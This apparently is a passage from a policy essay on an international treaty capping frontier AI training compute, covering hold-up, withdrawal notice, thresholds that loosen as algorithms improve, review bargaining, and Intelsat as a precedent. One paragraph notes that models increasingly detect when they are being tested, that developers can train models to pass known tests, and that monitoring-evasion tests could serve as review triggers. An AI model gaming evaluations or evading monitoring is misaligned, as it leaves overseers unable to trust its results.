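Hold-up would arise wherever compliance made it harder for a country to go back to training. Scher and colleagues propose requiring companies to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored building. Moving chips there would weaken a country's bargaining position only slightly, because it could expel the inspectors and start training again. Destroying chips would weaken it much more. If the United States and China destroyed the same number, China would suffer more, because American export controls would stop it from buying the best replacements.

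A ban on research would expose the United States instead. Chinese researchers make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the country, according to Qian. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian attributes this to the computing power, the pay and the chance to work on the most advanced models, and a ban would take away much of that. If some of these researchers went to China, the United States could not bring them back by letting the agreement expire.

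A country cannot take back information it has disclosed. Inspectors would learn where the data centres were and perhaps how companies trained their models. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the risks of their plan. The United States has more to lose from leaks because it has more methods worth copying, which makes Trump's reluctance to "open it up" understandable. China might worry more about revealing the location of a site that an opponent could later sabotage.

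Negotiators could reduce hold-up by keeping the early steps reversible and by scheduling irreversible steps of similar value for the same day. But reversible steps offer less protection. Sealing a rival's chips will not make a government feel much safer if the rival could restart them within a week.

### How long it takes to start training again

Notice of withdrawal protects the remaining party only if that party can be ready to train again by the time the notice runs out. It could probably switch chips that were still running existing models to training quickly, but building a new data centre would take much longer. Finke proposes four months' notice, which matches the construction time of the fastest-built frontier data centre so far. Among planned data centres that would use a gigawatt of power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, the fastest to build will take 12 months.

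Suppose both countries have dismantled their largest sites, and one secretly builds a replacement. It gives four months' notice of withdrawal when the site is nearly finished, and starts training the day the notice ends. If its rival begins building when notice is given and needs 12 months, the rival starts training eight months later, a gap longer than the average American lead. With 12 months' notice, both could start together, so a threat to leave would carry less bargaining power at a review.

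Long notice also has drawbacks. A government that discovered a secret project could not lawfully respond for a year, and might break the agreement instead. Long notice also gives a country outside the agreement more time to catch up, as Finke fears. Scher and colleagues think that the developer closest behind the United States and China would probably need a couple of years, which would leave time for a year's notice. That estimate may be optimistic, because the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Outsiders would therefore start near the frontier, even if they lacked the chips to go further.

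### How a fixed limit loosens

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that AI algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, while Scher and colleagues assume a threefold gain. At the higher rate, algorithms would be 216 times more efficient after three years (6 × 6 × 6). The table shows how much a fixed compute threshold would loosen at different rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After three years | After five years |
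|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Threefold (Scher and colleagues) | 3 | 27 | 243 |
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 6 | 216 | 7,776 |

To keep the limit as strict as it was at signing, at the sixfold rate, the parties would have to lower it from 10²⁴ to about 4.6 × 10²¹ operations within three years. That is less than half of 10²², the level below which Scher and colleagues would let companies train without approval or monitoring. Unless the parties had acted sooner, a company could match the strongest training run allowed at signing without telling anyone, about five months before the first review conference. A small site would be enough, since sixteen H100 chips working at 40 per cent of their rated speed could perform 10²² operations in under three weeks.

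Existing rules already have this problem. Anthropic once supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation in California, but most of the models it released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

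The estimate of a sixfold yearly gain could be too low or too high for a period under a treaty. If AI doubled the speed of research, two years of progress would fit into one and the yearly gain would be 36-fold. But researchers need computing power for their experiments, so a cap that restricted those experiments should slow progress. Nobody has measured the rate under such a cap.

A limit on research would slow the yearly gain from better algorithms. If it cut that gain from sixfold to twofold, the threshold would loosen by a factor of eight in three years instead of 216, and a three-year review might be frequent enough. But compliance would be harder to check, because a small team working on a better algorithm leaves few traces, while inspectors can find a large data centre by its power use. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. A research limit would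 also remove one of the main American advantages, and each side's number of chips would matter more at the review.

### Frequent reviews mean frequent bargaining

If the parties adjusted the threshold every three months, it would loosen by a factor of only about 1.6 between meetings. But they would meet 12 times in three years instead of once, and at each meeting either government could ask for something in return for its consent. In the USMCA review, such demands spread easily to other subjects. Between the United States and China, export controls and Taiwan would be obvious subjects for such demands.

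Deadlock would also favor one side. In several of the older treaties, continuing on the same terms protected the party that was losing power. A fixed compute threshold, however, becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. A country that gained most from better algorithms could therefore get a looser limit by refusing to lower the threshold, or demand concessions in return for agreeing to each reduction. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give both the United States and China a veto, so either could do this.

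### Drafting choices and their costs

Negotiators could let the limits continue until the parties replaced them, so that no government could end them by blocking a decision. To stop the limits from loosening, the treaty could lower the threshold automatically, for example to a sixth of its level each year, unless the parties agreed otherwise. The Iran deal's sanctions mechanism worked similarly, since those who opposed the default had to win a vote to prevent it.

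An automatic reduction might follow the wrong schedule. If algorithms improved only threefold a year, a limit that fell sixfold a year would be eight times too strict after three years. It would block harmless work, and the country that wanted to loosen it would have to offer something in return for the other's consent. Governments would also be warier of signing limits with no end date.

Another option is to separate technical adjustment from political renegotiation, as the Montreal Protocol does. Experts could update the threshold several times a year, while governments reconsidered the whole agreement every few years. The experts would need the power to change what the treaty measures as well as the level of the threshold. A limit that counted only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, would now miss most of the computing used in training. The consulting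 firm SemiAnalysis, which Qian cites, estimates that pretraining fell from 67 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to a projected 7 per cent by late 2026, while later stages of training grew from 5 to 55 per cent.

A recent debate between the two companies shows how a single measure can fail. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training (lower is better). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out its drawbacks. A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3 model. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but also a lower score on Anthropic's version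 of the Epoch index, 137 against 149.

Technical decisions would still have political effects. McCandlish thinks lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. A committee that set the threshold or chose what to measure would partly be deciding which companies, and which country, had to stop, so both governments would try to control who sat on it.

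Voting rules could prevent either power from controlling the limits alone. The treaty might require both the United States and China to agree before the parties loosened a limit, but let one of them tighten it with the support of most other members. That would remove the incentive to block a tighter limit to win concessions. But either power might then have to obey a limit it had voted against, and neither seems likely to accept that without an easy right to withdraw. Such a right would restore much of the bargaining power the voting rule was meant to remove.

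Evidence, rather than a date, could trigger a review. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would pass each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan prefers to combine several kinds of evidence, including measurements of how much AI is speeding up research and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. This kind of trigger gives governments less to bargain over but more reason to dispute the evidence. Companies can train models to do well on a known test, and models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

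Someone would also have to collect the evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company with employee-like access, and has committed Anthropic to doing so. Evaluators whom both governments trusted would make a review trigger harder to manipulate. But if China or the United States sent evaluators into the other's companies, the risk of leaks would be greater than under almost any other form of inspection.

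Finally, the parties could fix compensation when they sign. China might receive access to American computing power for permitted uses in return for accepting limits that continued after its own chip industry had caught up. If the United States shipped chips, it could not get them back, and China could ask for more at the next review. If it instead sold China computing time in American data centres, it could cut off access at any moment, so China would bear the risk. Regular instalments would divide the risk, but no schedule can allow for the possibility that AI will be more valuable in five years than the negotiators expected.

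### Intelsat: a leader that gave up power on schedule

In the 1960s the United States dominated Intelsat, an international organisation that built and ran a global system of communications satellites. It agreed in advance to renegotiate the arrangement, and then accepted a smaller role. The research group Forethought has studied Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

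The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in 1964. Each member's votes depended on its use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States received 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. On important decisions it also needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so their support was then enough for the United States, and the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

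In return for these terms, the United States agreed to convene talks on permanent terms. The talks began in 1969, and the parties agreed on a text in May 1971. The definitive agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system. It also moved management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself by 1979, and created a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems.

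| | Interim agreements (1964) | Definitive agreement (1971) |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1%, with a minimum of 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat, after a transition until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |

Both sides had expected this, because they thought the American lead in satellites would shrink. The Europeans, in the position of Meyer's ascendant state, therefore wanted to bargain again later. The Americans knew the later terms would be worse for them and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. They accepted the duty to renegotiate because they wanted a quick success in the space race and control over early decisions, especially the choice of satellite type. By the time the talks began, they had most of what they wanted, and the system reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast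 the moon landing.

The United States also needed its partners. Other countries had to build or permit ground stations, and an international body, in which each country had one vote, allocated radio frequencies. A system imposed by the Americans would also have been poor propaganda against the Soviet Union. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a leader will give up power on schedule when it expects to lose some of it anyway and still needs its partners.

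Those conditions may not hold for AI. Forethought acknowledges that if American dominance is likely to grow, the United States may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. AI also has greater military importance than communications satellites did, which makes it harder to share. But the United States depends more on its allies for chips than it did for satellites, so they have more bargaining power.

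Intelsat was also a joint project among friendly countries, whereas a limit on AI training would restrain rivals. The United States kept the Soviet Union out of the original talks partly because it feared the Soviets would deliberately delay them. Forethought suggests that an AGI project should likewise begin with a few allies, though it recognises that including China could reduce the risk of a dangerous race.

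Timing may be the largest difference between Intelsat and an AI project. Intelsat's members waited about nine years for the new terms, and by then satellites had not made the United States powerful enough to ignore the other members. If an AI project succeeded during its interim period, the leading country might no longer need its partners when it was due to share control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on Intelsat and tries to avoid locking in major decisions early. The group's earlier report leaves open whether members could enforce their commitments if one of them gained a decisive advantage first.
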